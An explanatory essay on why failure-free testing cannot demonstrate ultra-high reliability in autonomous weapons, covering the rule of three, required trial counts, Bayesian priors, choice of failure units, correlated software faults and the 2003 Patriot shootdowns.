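# The limits of failure-free testing as evidence of ultra-high reliability in autonomous weapons

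## What counts as a failure of an autonomous weapon, and how is it tested?

Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without a human operator carrying out those steps. Armed forces test such weapons before fielding them. Testing is called failure-free when nobody observes a failure in any trial, which is the best result a test programme can have. A failure-free record is evidence of reliability, but it cannot rule out failure rates below a limit that depends on the number of trials. Engineers call a reliability requirement ultra-high when demonstrating it through failure-free testing would take an infeasible number of trials. They met this problem earlier in safety-critical software and nuclear weapons. The same problem arises with autonomous weapons because a weapon that picks its own targets must almost never pick the wrong one.

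### The weapon

The closest thing to an agreed definition of an autonomous weapon is in paragraph 25 of a report that a UN body, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (the GGE on LAWS), adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. It covers "one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In November 2026, the 128 states at a follow-up conference agreed to start drafting an international instrument (The Brussels Times, *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*, 2026).

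Whether a weapon falls under the paragraph depends on its capability. Shortly before the adoption, the group's chair read out how delegations understood the text. According to a United Nations transcript produced by speech-recognition software, he said that a system's purpose or primary function makes no difference. He added that humans have chosen the target if they pick out a particular enemy formation and send the weapon against it, but that the weapon is autonomous if they give it a category, such as air-defence radars, and it determines which members of the category to attack.

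Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the words "operating together" are hard to apply to a network of sensors, computers and launchers. The units that spot, validate and fire on a target may change with the circumstances, he writes, so nobody can necessarily tell in advance which combination is the weapon system. A tester has to specify the combination, because a trial record applies only to the one tested. The phrase about loss of life can be ignored when assessing reliability, because the statistics are the same whether a weapon targets soldiers or unattended radars.

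A weapon is not autonomous in this sense just because it guides itself. *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, gives the example of LUCAS, a one-way attack drone that the US military used against Iran in February 2026. LUCAS navigates towards its target by itself, but if a human chose that target, the drone only delivers the force. The Phalanx gun, in service with the US Navy since 1980, qualifies as autonomous because it searches for targets, evaluates threats, tracks and fires without operator input. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that armed forces have so far used such systems mainly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians, and expects machine learning to widen the range of both targets and places.

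### One engagement, from launch to strike

A loitering munition is a small aircraft that carries both sensors and a warhead. It circles over an area until it attacks something, and the attack destroys it. The Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries makes to hunt air-defence radars, is a convenient example because Sari has described its operating sequence using the manufacturer's material.

Before launching a Harpy, people decide that active hostile radars are military objectives, assemble a library of the signals such radars emit, set how close a match must be before the weapon attacks, and program the area in which it will circle. They do not need to know where any radar is. The Harpy circles the programmed area and searches for radar emissions. When it detects one, it compares the signal with the library and dives onto the emitter if the match is close enough. If the radar stops transmitting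 before impact, the Harpy breaks off the attack.

Moyes (2020), in *Target profiles*, describes the general pattern as a sequence in which sensors produce data about the surroundings, analysis of those data determines what to do, and the system applies force at a specific time and place if certain conditions hold. This happens within an "envelope" of time and space in which no human takes part.

People cannot settle before launch whether an object the sensor detects will belong to the category they had in mind. *Target Selection by Machines* (Sari, Lieber Institute, 2026) illustrates this with mobile rocket launchers. Everyone may agree that launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object now in view is a launcher or an ice-cream van. A test of an autonomous weapon mainly examines whether the weapon identifies such objects correctly.

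### How an engagement fails

An autonomous weapon can fail by attacking the wrong object, acting outside the area or time its users set, continuing after someone orders it to stop, or not striking at all.

An autonomous weapon can attack the wrong object because of an error in identifying a target or in tracking it. Rafael's SPICE-250 bomb, which Sari discusses alongside the Harpy, learns the characteristics of target types before a strike and compares its camera's view with them. These characteristics are proxies for the legally relevant ones, so the bomb can mistake a civilian object that shares them for a target. The bomb must also track the right object from detection to impact, and a tracking error can make it hit a nearby object instead.

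*Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), a collection of invented cases from the UN's disarmament research institute, includes a strike on a military supply convoy in a mountain pass before dawn. Light commercial vehicles use the same road. The listed risks include the weapon misclassifying civilian trade vehicles when fog and tree cover limit identification, and mistaking civilian movement for an escort. Six conditions, including weather, electronic interference and terrain that blocks the sensors, can each be set to favourable, adverse or uncertain.

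Limits on area and time are among the main safeguards that states discuss. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft that is looser than a treaty, delegations asked states to restrict the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake on its own. A navigation error can take the weapon outside its permitted area. The draft also provides for people to be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or for it to destroy or disable itself. Operators of loitering munitions can typically abort a strike, according to European Security & Defence's *Tightening the sensor to shooter loop* (2025), but the abort order has to reach the weapon, and in the adverse version of the mountain-pass case electronic interference cuts the communication link.

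A wrongful engagement is an attack by the weapon on something that its users did not mean it to attack, such as the ice-cream van. An attack on a genuine launcher also counts if the launcher is on the wrong side of the boundary or the operator has already called off the strike, because the users did not mean the weapon to attack it there or then. The term excludes harm to bystanders from a strike on the right target, which lawyers judge under the separate rule of proportionality. It also excludes earlier human mistakes, such as a commander wrongly putting a class of civilian trucks on the target list.

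A munition that fails to strike is a lesser problem than one that strikes the wrong target. It may leave an enemy launcher in action, which can also lead to deaths, but a commander can allow for duds by sending a second munition. Nobody can undo a wrongful engagement, and its victims may have no part in the fighting. The legal stakes are also higher. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military objectives. Sari argues that when a weapon selects its own targets, the machine must do part of this verification after activation. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that users must satisfy themselves at the moment of activation that every possible strike will be lawful. These legal positions differ greatly, but under either one the user depends on evidence, gathered beforehand,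 of how often the weapon gets a target wrong.

Missed targets and wrongful engagements also trade off against each other. A designer who demands a closer match before attack makes wrongful engagements rarer and missed targets more common. A munition that never attacked would cause no wrongful engagements, but it would have no military use. American engineers treated the two failures separately in the 1990s, when they planned LOCAAS, a miniature munition that was to search 50 square kilometres by itself. A programme summary on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists both a high probability of reporting targets and a low rate of attacks on false ones. A report that a weapon "worked" in every test therefore means little unless the testers state which failure they were looking for.

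### Trials

A trial is one occasion on which the weapon could fail and the testers can tell whether it did. A trial for wrongful engagement needs a weapon in its working configuration, a scene containing something the weapon might wrongly attack, and observers who know what every object in the scene is. A flight over an otherwise empty range with one rocket launcher can expose a dud, but it gives almost no information about whether the weapon would attack a civilian vehicle such as an ice-cream van.

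In a live engagement, testers launch the real munition and let it search, select and strike. Every part of the sequence runs under real conditions, including the dive and any abort in the last seconds. Each trial that ends in a strike uses up a munition, range time and often a target vehicle. Testers cannot put civilians in the scene, so they use dummies, remote-controlled vans and empty buildings instead.

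Testers can instead keep the live sensors and leave out the warhead. They mount the seeker under an aircraft, or fly the munition and recover it, and log each object the weapon would have attacked. The same unit can fly again the next day, and it can pass over real traffic in fog without endangering anyone below. This method does not test the end of the engagement, after the attack decision, when the tracker can slip off the target or an abort can fail.

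In a simulation, the weapon's software runs on a computer against synthetic sensor data. Trials are cheap, and the scene can include crowds, schools and ambulances. The delegations behind the 2025 draft wanted testing to include "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments", but realism is the weak point. The simulation gap is the chance that an engagement succeeds in simulation and fails in reality.

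Whatever the method, trials provide evidence about the conditions in which testers run them. These may differ from the weapon's operational profile, which is the mix of conditions and inputs it meets in use. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask anyone planning the mountain-pass strike whether the developers designed, tested and configured the weapon for fog, low cloud and strong winds. Trials without failures on clear desert mornings do not show that the weapon is reliable in those conditions.

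### Failure probability and confidence

The failure probability, p, is the chance that a single engagement in the conditions of use is wrongful. It depends on both the weapon and the setting. The same munition may have a tiny p over open desert and a far larger p in a foggy pass with village traffic. Testers cannot observe p directly, only the outcomes of engagements, and in a short test a weapon with a small p will usually produce the same outcomes as one that cannot fail.

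A confidence level expresses how strongly a test result rules out failure probabilities worse than a stated limit. Suppose a manufacturer announces after a failure-free test that the weapon's failure probability, p, is below one in a hundred, with 95% confidence. This means that if p were one in a hundred or worse, the chance of completing that many trials without a failure would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the weapon works 95% of the time, as people often assume, or that there is a 95% chance that p is below the limit. The latter claim requires a prior, a probability distribution for p stated before the trials, which the trials alone do not supply.

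A reliability claim therefore means little unless it states both a limit on the failure probability p and a confidence level. More trials do not change p, but they allow a more precise claim about it. Better engineering lowers p, though a short test may not show the difference.

Engineers also use "confidence" for the score that target-recognition software gives a match, so "match score" is a less confusing name. A score of 99% applies to one object, and it becomes information about p only when testers have checked how often matches with that score are correct.

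### An invented munition

A hypothetical loitering munition searches a set area for mobile rocket launchers and attacks the ones it finds. Its manufacturer has tested it in 300 live engagements on a test range, with launchers and ordinary vehicles present, and observed no wrongful engagement. An army plans to use the munition in a campaign of 10,000 autonomous engagements. The manufacturer claims a failure probability of one in a million.

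The 300 trials are an observation. The 10,000 engagements are the campaign's exposure, meaning the number of chances to fail during it. The one-in-a-million figure is a claim about p, and it may well be true, since the test results don't contradict it. But a munition much less reliable than the manufacturer claims could easily have completed the same trials without a failure.

We can assume, in the manufacturer's favor, that the range reproduced the operational profile of the campaign, that the software stays the same between test and use, and that the observers would have noticed any wrongful engagement. The remaining dispute is over how unreliable the munition could be and still pass all 300 trials.

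## How low a failure rate can failure-free trials show?

If each engagement has probability p of being wrongful, and the outcome of one doesn't affect the others, then n engagements all go right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A munition that picks the wrong target one time in ten therefore has a 35% chance of completing ten trials without a failure, and a less than 5% chance of completing 29.

### The bound and the rule of three

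To find the limit on p at 95% confidence, set the chance of a clean record at 5% and solve:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A failure-free record rules out values of p above this limit, but every smaller value remains possible, including zero. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the limit at any confidence level c as 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n).

The rule of three approximates this limit without the need to compute a 300th root. Taking natural logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 2.996/n, which the rule rounds up to 3/n. For 300 trials the exact limit is 0.994% and the rule gives 1%. For ten trials the exact limit is 26% and the rule gives 30%. The rule errs on the cautious side because it overstates the limit.

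The rule comes from medical statistics. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, credit it to a 1981 note by Louis and a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" The 1983 article is about records such as a surgeon's unbroken run of successes or an airline that has never had a fatality. One of its examples is a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one had a reaction. Because 3/167 is 1.8%, that record is compatible with a reaction rate twelve times the old agent's. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, later urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero.

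### How many trials a claim needs

Solving the same equation for n gives the number of failure-free trials needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most p: n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), rounded up. The table also shows the number needed at two other confidence levels, and the number needed at 95% if one trial fails.

| Claim: p is below | Clean trials, 50% confidence | Clean trials, 95% confidence | Clean trials, 99% confidence | Trials with one failure, 95% confidence |
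|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 44 | 46 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4,742 |
| one in a million | about 693,000 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million | about 4.7 million |

Lowering the limit on the failure rate tenfold takes ten times as many failure-free trials. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), a paper on certifying software, uses the same arithmetic to calculate that a limit of one in a billion requires roughly three billion runs.

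The clean-trial columns apply only if there are no failures, but a weapon that barely meets the required failure rate will usually fail at least once during the test. A weapon whose p is exactly one in a million has a 5% chance of completing three million trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, its p would have to be about one in 28 million.

If one trial fails and the testers keep it in the count, they need the chance of seeing at most one failure to fall to 5%. That chance is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which reaches 5% when n is about 4.74/p. One failure therefore raises the number of trials needed by nearly 60%. It also makes the rule of three useless as a mental shortcut, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out.

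### The invented munition again

The manufacturer's 300 clean engagements show, at 95% confidence, that p is below about 1%. The claim was one in a million, about ten thousand times lower. Here is how often munitions of different quality would pass the same test:

| True p | Chance of passing all 300 trials |
|---|---|
| one in a million | 99.97% |
| 0.01% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 4.9% |

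A munition with a p of 0.1% has a failure rate a thousand times higher than the manufacturer claims, but it has a 74% chance of passing all 300 trials. It would make about ten wrongful engagements on average in a campaign of 10,000. The test is good at catching a munition with a p of 2%, which has a 0.2% chance of passing, but it hardly separates munitions whose p is below about 0.1%.

If one of the 300 engagements had been wrongful, the upper limit on the failure rate would have risen from about 1% to about 1.6%. The manufacturer would have needed another 173 trials without a failure to bring it back to 1%. Supporting the original claim would take about three million failure-free engagements, or about 820 years of testing at ten live engagements a day.

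### Hours and miles

Some systems, such as driverless cars, can fail at any moment, so their use doesn't divide naturally into trials. The usual model is a Poisson process, in which failures occur at a constant average rate, λ, per hour or per mile. The chance of no failure in t hours is then e^(−λt). Setting that equal to 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/t, which is the rule of three with hours in place of trials. A thousand failure-free hours therefore show, at 95% confidence, a rate below about three per thousand hours. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, tabulates the same multiples for trials and hours. Showing a limit of 10⁻ˣ takes 3 × 10ˣ failure-free uses or hours at 95% confidence and 4.6 × 10ˣ at 99%.

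The best-known application is to driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on US roads in 2013, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as a trial, Kalra and Paddock calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, about 12.5 years.

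More common failures require far less test driving. Reported injuries occur 77 times per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough, which the same fleet could drive in about two months. The required distance also depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for components, and at that level their formula reduces the 275 million miles to about 64 million. At 99%, it gives about 420 million.

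They present the 275 million miles as a minimum, since real cars will have fatal crashes. If the death rate equalled the human one, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, enough for 96 deaths.

At the time of the RAND calculation, Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that grew out of that project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the calculation. The zero-failure formula doesn't apply to those miles, though, because they included serious crashes. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with about 58 for average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. That is strong evidence about serious crashes as a group, but it does not settle the question about deaths,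 which Waymo counts together with serious injuries.

Ordinary crashes are frequent enough to compare much sooner. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, found in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that about 50 million driverless miles were enough to show a crash rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. Armed forces can't accumulate exposure this way before fielding a weapon, because Waymo's miles come from carrying passengers and the equivalent for a munition is combat.

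### Bayes' rule and the flat prior

A commander who wants to know how probable each possible value of p is can use Bayes' rule, once somebody has stated a prior. The rule multiplies the prior probability of each value by the chance that a weapon with that p would produce the observed record, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose an army's evaluator thinks only two values of p are possible, one in a million and one in a thousand, and gives each a 50% chance. After 300 clean trials, she multiplies the first 50% by 0.9997 and the second by 0.74, then rescales them to sum to 100%. Her belief in the manufacturer's claim of one in a million rises to 57%. After 3,000 clean trials it would reach 95%. She needs only about a thousandth of the trials otherwise required because she excluded every value between the two before testing began. If p were actually one in 100,000, the munition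 would almost certainly pass all 3,000 trials, and she would be 95% sure of a failure rate ten times lower than the true one.

An evaluator who doesn't want to build in such an opinion can use a flat prior, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean trials, the probability that p exceeds u is then (1 − u)ⁿ⁺¹. Setting this equal to 5% gives the earlier formula with n + 1 in place of n, so the flat prior has exactly the same effect on the limit as one extra clean trial. For the munition, it lowers the limit from 0.994% to 0.990%.

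The same one-trial difference appears in the literature on software. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, say that 4,602 failure-free uses support a failure probability below 0.1% with 99% confidence, while the table above gives 4,603. With the flat prior, the evaluator may also say there is a 95% chance that the munition's p is below 0.99%.

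Winkler and colleagues do not consider the flat prior neutral. It puts half of the belief on values of p above 50%, so an evaluator who used it would be giving even odds that the munition attacks the wrong thing in most of its engagements. Nobody who had watched its development would believe that. Other priors that statisticians use to express ignorance give quite different limits when the data contain no failures. The Jeffreys prior, for example, concentrates belief near 0 and near 1, and would lower the munition's limit to about 0.64%.

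Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior that reflects what people already know. For the contrast agent, they start from the old agent's reaction rate of 0.15% and suppose a 95% chance that the new agent's rate is below 0.75%. After the same 167 patients with no reactions, the 95% upper limit is 0.11%, about one-sixteenth of the limit from the rule of three.

They also warn against treating a limit as an estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three limit as the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while using their best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%. Assuming a high false-positive rate is cautious when judging the test, but it understates the risk to a child who tests positive.

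In weapons testing, the more likely mistake is adding together the limits for separate components. If a manufacturer runs 300 failure-free trials each on the seeker, the tracker and the navigation, the upper limit on each component's failure rate is 1%, and the three limits add up to 3%. If the manufacturer had instead run 300 failure-free trials of the complete engagement, they would have supported a limit of 1%.

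The RAND calculation has also drawn criticism over the choice of prior. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions, and that these justify some confidence before the first mile, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to that confidence. The same contributor still finds the best-case arithmetic useful, because people go on claiming great safety from far too little evidence. I think the weapon manufacturer's 300 trials are an example of such evidence. Conservative Bayesian inference tries to determine whether a defensible prior can reduce the number of trials needed below three million.

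### Four assumptions

All these figures, with or without a prior, depend on four assumptions: the trials are independent, the system does not change, the trials come from the operational profile, and the testers notice every failure. They also depend on software having a failure probability at all. A program that fails in certain circumstances will fail whenever those exact circumstances recur, so some software experts once concluded that it was meaningless to speak of probability. Bishop and colleagues reply that the uncertainty lies in which circumstances will arise, and when. For the munition, the uncertainty is in which vehicles, weather and light it will meet.

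Independence means that the result of one trial does not affect the chance of failure in the next. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) doubt that software often satisfies this condition. They give the example of a program that counts its own runs in a 16-bit counter. It works 65,535 times and fails on the next run, when the counter wraps round to zero. Ladkin considers the condition achievable for software that returns to a known initial state after each use, and a munition that starts up afresh for each flight may qualify. But if the testers ran all 300 trials in one week against the same four vehicles, whatever made the task easy that week applied to every trial, so the trials provide less evidence than 300 independent ones.

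The system must also stay the same. Daniels and Tudor point out that the result holds only for the software version and hardware tested. If engineers fix a fault after a failure, they have to restart the count unless they can justify keeping the earlier trials. A manufacturer that had one wrongful engagement, corrected the software and then ran 300 failure-free trials may report those 300, but may not add earlier trials as though they came from the same munition.

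Even small departures from the operational profile can matter a great deal. Ladkin describes assessors checking a program that its developer said did not depend on GPS signals. When they switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. No number of failure-free hours without jamming would have revealed this, and jamming is common in war. The profile also includes duration. Daniels and Tudor note that running a million copies of a program for one hour each gives little assurance about the second hour. Similarly, three hundred engagements that each end within ten minutes of launch give little assurance about a munition that will circle for several hours.

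Finally, the testers have to notice every failure, including any that another fault hides. Suppose the munition locks onto a civilian van, loses it behind a building, and then finds and destroys the launcher. Observers who look only at the wreckage will record a success. If testers catch a fraction d of the wrongful engagements, a clean record limits only the rate of failures they would have caught, and the limit on p becomes 3/(n × d). If half of the failures go unnoticed, 300 clean trials show that p is below 2%.

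## In what unit should failures be counted, and how low must the rate be?

The manufacturer of the invented munition claims a failure rate of one in a million. This could mean one wrongful attack per million engagements, per million hours of search, or per million objects that the munition detects and classifies. The per-object rate is the easiest for a developer to measure, because a day of recorded flight may show thousands of objects. It is also the most flattering, because a munition may classify a thousand objects in one flight, and misclassifying just one could lead to a wrongful attack.

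### Converting between units

Let q be the chance that the munition attacks a given object that is not a target. If it assesses m such objects during an engagement, and its errors are independent, the chance that the engagement is wrongful is

p = 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

which is very nearly m × q when that product is small. With q at one in a million and 1,000 objects per engagement, p is about 0.1%. A campaign of 10,000 engagements would then produce about 10 wrongful engagements on average. If the manufacturer meant one in a million per engagement, the average would be 0.01.

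The table converts the per-object claim into other units, assuming that each munition searches for two hours, passes 500 non-targets an hour and flies in a mission of ten munitions.

| Unit | Wrongful engagements per unit | Failure-free testing needed to show it, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Object assessed | one in a million | 3 million objects |
| Hour of search | one in 2,000 | 6,000 hours |
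| Engagement | one in 1,000 | 3,000 engagements |
| Mission of ten munitions | about one in 100 | 300 missions |
| Campaign of 10,000 engagements | about 10 | 0.3 of a campaign |

Every row describes the same munition and the same amount of flying, so a manufacturer gains nothing by changing the unit. If the test range was as crowded as the campaign will be, the munition assessed 300,000 objects in its 300 failure-free trials. The rule of three then gives a limit of one failure per 100,000 objects, and multiplying by 1,000 objects per engagement gives the same 1% per engagement as before.

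This conversion goes wrong if testers count the same object many times. Software that classifies a van thirty times a second produces 1,800 classifications a minute, but they all concern one van in the same light, so they will tend to be right or wrong together. The per-object rate also leaves out tracking errors after the decision to attack, which can happen at most once per engagement, however many objects the munition has passed. If the probability of such an error in an engagement is r, then p is roughly m × q + r.

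A failure rate per hour suits a loitering munition because its chances to fail grow as it circles. But the same software has one-hundredth of the hourly rate over a desert track with five vehicles an hour as over a road with 500. A commander can therefore reduce the rate as much by choosing the quieter place as an engineer can by making the classifier a hundred times better. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, confirms that armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons mainly where civilians are absent. Good results there partly reflect a small number of encounters, m, and would not carry over to a road with traffic.

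### Campaign exposure

The 300 clean trials support a 1% limit on the failure rate, so the army cannot yet rule out about 100 wrongful engagements in the campaign of 10,000.

By the same arithmetic, testers need about 3N/K failure-free trials to show, at 95% confidence, that a campaign of N engagements will average fewer than K wrongful ones. Getting the average below one takes three times as many failure-free trials as the campaign has engagements, or 30,000 in this case. Even then, a munition exactly at that limit would have a 63% chance of at least one wrongful engagement during the campaign.

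Ten thousand engagements is a small campaign by the standards of the war in Ukraine. Ukrainian drones hit more than 200,000 targets in June 2026, according to StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026), a brief report on a military news site. At that pace, 10,000 engagements take about a day and a half. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, attributes over 95% of battlefield strikes to drones (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026). Both figures cover drones of every kind, most of which people steer.

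A growing number of those drones fly the last stretch by themselves. Hunder and Balmforth reported for Reuters in July 2025 that Auterion, a US defence company, would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a $50 million Pentagon contract. The kits let a drone track and hit a target up to a kilometre away. A year later Auterion and the Ukrainian manufacturer Skyfall began delivering 50,000 Shrike drones with similar equipment (Rozouvan, 2026, *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine*). The operator marks a target through the drone's camera, and the drone locks on and flies into it, even if jamming cuts the radio link.

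A person chooses the target, so these are not autonomous weapons in the sense used here. But they can still track the wrong object, and their numbers suggest how quickly autonomous weapons would build up exposure. If 50,000 drones each had a 1% chance of a wrongful engagement, about 500 would attack the wrong thing. At one in a million, the chance of even one such attack in the whole delivery would be about 5%.

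Some Russian weapons in the same war go further and can find, select and strike targets without an operator, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Ukrainian investigators believe that AI chose the final target of a drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, according to *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), an article in the Norwegian outlet Tu.no based on reporting by *The New York Times*. The drone was heading for a petrol station when it crashed into a wall, and the wreckage killed them. Outsiders can count such deaths but cannot calculate a rate in any unit, because they don't know how many engagements the software has carried out.

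### Identical software can fail all at once

An expected number is an average over many imagined campaigns, and a single real campaign may come out very differently. Suppose munitions A and B both have an average p of 0.1%, so that each makes an average of 10 wrongful engagements in a campaign of 10,000 engagements. A's errors are independent, and nearly every campaign produces between 4 and 17 of them. B has a software fault that only one kind of jamming triggers. There is a 1% chance that the enemy uses that jamming throughout the campaign, in which case B attacks the wrong object in 10% of its engagements. B therefore makes no wrongful engagements in 99 campaigns out of 100 and about 1,000 in the other.

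B is also harder to catch in testing. A has a 74% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure, but B passes every time if the testers never use the jammer that triggers its fault. To show that fewer than 1% of the situations that might arise in a campaign would trigger such a fault, testers would need failure-free results in about 300 independently chosen situations, however many flights they made in each.

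Statisticians describe the effect with a correlation, ρ, between the outcomes of any two engagements. Over N engagements, this correlation multiplies the variance of the number of failures by 1 + (N − 1)ρ. With 10,000 engagements, a correlation of only 0.001 multiplies the variance by 11 and more than triples the standard deviation. For B, the correlation is about 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 100 wrongful engagements, compared with about 3 for A.

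Jamming over Kyiv is a real example of a shared trigger. In *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a *Financial Times* report, the presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov describes how Russian drones with automatic target detection respond to jamming. Under the standard program the drone keeps searching until it runs out of fuel, and under another it strikes wherever it is. Stanovych (2026), in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*, reports Beskrestnov's view that electronic warfare can neither bring these drones down nor redirect them. The behaviour is deliberate, but every drone running the same program responds to the same jammer in the same way, and an average over flights without jamming would miss this.

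### The Patriot in 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that detects aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq it shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. In one case the system classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and in the other as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the system's performance. Patriot was not fully autonomous, since operators could intervene, but the Board describes the operating protocol as largely automatic and says the army had trained operators to trust the software.

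Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Board counts eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights within reach of about 60 Patriot fire units. The Board puts the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. It estimates that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely error could lead to a shootdown.

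The two shootdowns look quite different depending on the unit:

| Unit | Exposure in the war | Rate of wrongful engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft observed by a fire unit | about 2.5 million, if every unit could observe every flight once | about one in 1.2 million |
| Coalition flight | 41,000 | one in 20,500 |
| Fire unit in service for a day | about 1,800 | one in 900 |
| Engagement | 11, counting nine missiles and two aircraft | 2 in 11 |

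The figure in the second row is the one a pilot would care about, though a maker of air-defence systems could advertise the one in the top row. To rule out a rate of one shootdown per 20,500 flights before the war, testers would have needed about 61,500 flights past Patriot batteries without a shootdown, 50% more than the coalition flew in the war.

The Board often found too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong, so it cannot show that one fault caused both shootdowns, but it does identify weaknesses that the batteries shared. The radio system by which aircraft identify themselves as friendly performed very poorly, and weak links to other radars could leave a battery largely on its own. The designers had built the automatic protocol for heavy missile attacks, not for a sky full of friendly aircraft. The identification system had already performed badly in many training exercises,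 and the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* notes that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in an evaluation in March 2000. The armed forces had this evidence before the war but did not act on it firmly enough. The Board recommended giving operators more control.

### How low is low enough?

The case for a very low failure rate rests on exposure and on the fact that nobody can undo a wrongful engagement. ICRC (2026) adds that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. If so, nobody is in a position to catch the software's errors, and preventing wrongful engagements depends entirely on the software's own failure rate.

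An army that accepts this argument can decide how many wrongful engagements it would tolerate in a campaign and calculate p from that number. The table below gives the required values of p for the campaign of 10,000 engagements and the testing each would take. The last column assumes ten live engagements a day.

| Bar | p must be below | Clean trials, 95% confidence | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
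| Fewer than 100 on average | 1% | 299 | a month |
| Fewer than 10 on average | 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 months |
| Fewer than 1 on average | 0.01% | about 30,000 | 8 years |
| A 95% chance of none at all | about 5 in a million | about 584,000 | 160 years |
| One in a million per engagement | one in a million | about 3 million | 820 years |

A large army could perhaps do the testing required for the second row. The failure rates most people would call "almost never" begin around the fourth row, where live testing is infeasible.

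Bars of this kind are costly, and they also ignore what the army would do without the weapon. If the alternative is artillery fire into the same valley, a munition that fails a strict bar might still save lives. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, makes this case at length. It points out that commanders can misidentify civilians as combatants in good faith, and it argues that states should encourage the technology instead of banning it. Its examples include the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it.

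The bridge is a good argument for precision, but people had chosen it as the target, so the example doesn't show how often a machine would choose the wrong one. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) comes closer. It says that a commander could reasonably rely on an automated assessment if its rate of false positives was very low, even compared with a person's, and the context of the operation supported the assessment. That passage concerns software that advises a human, while for weapons that select targets by themselves, the paper asks for "sufficient reliability". It gives no figure for the machine or the person in either case.

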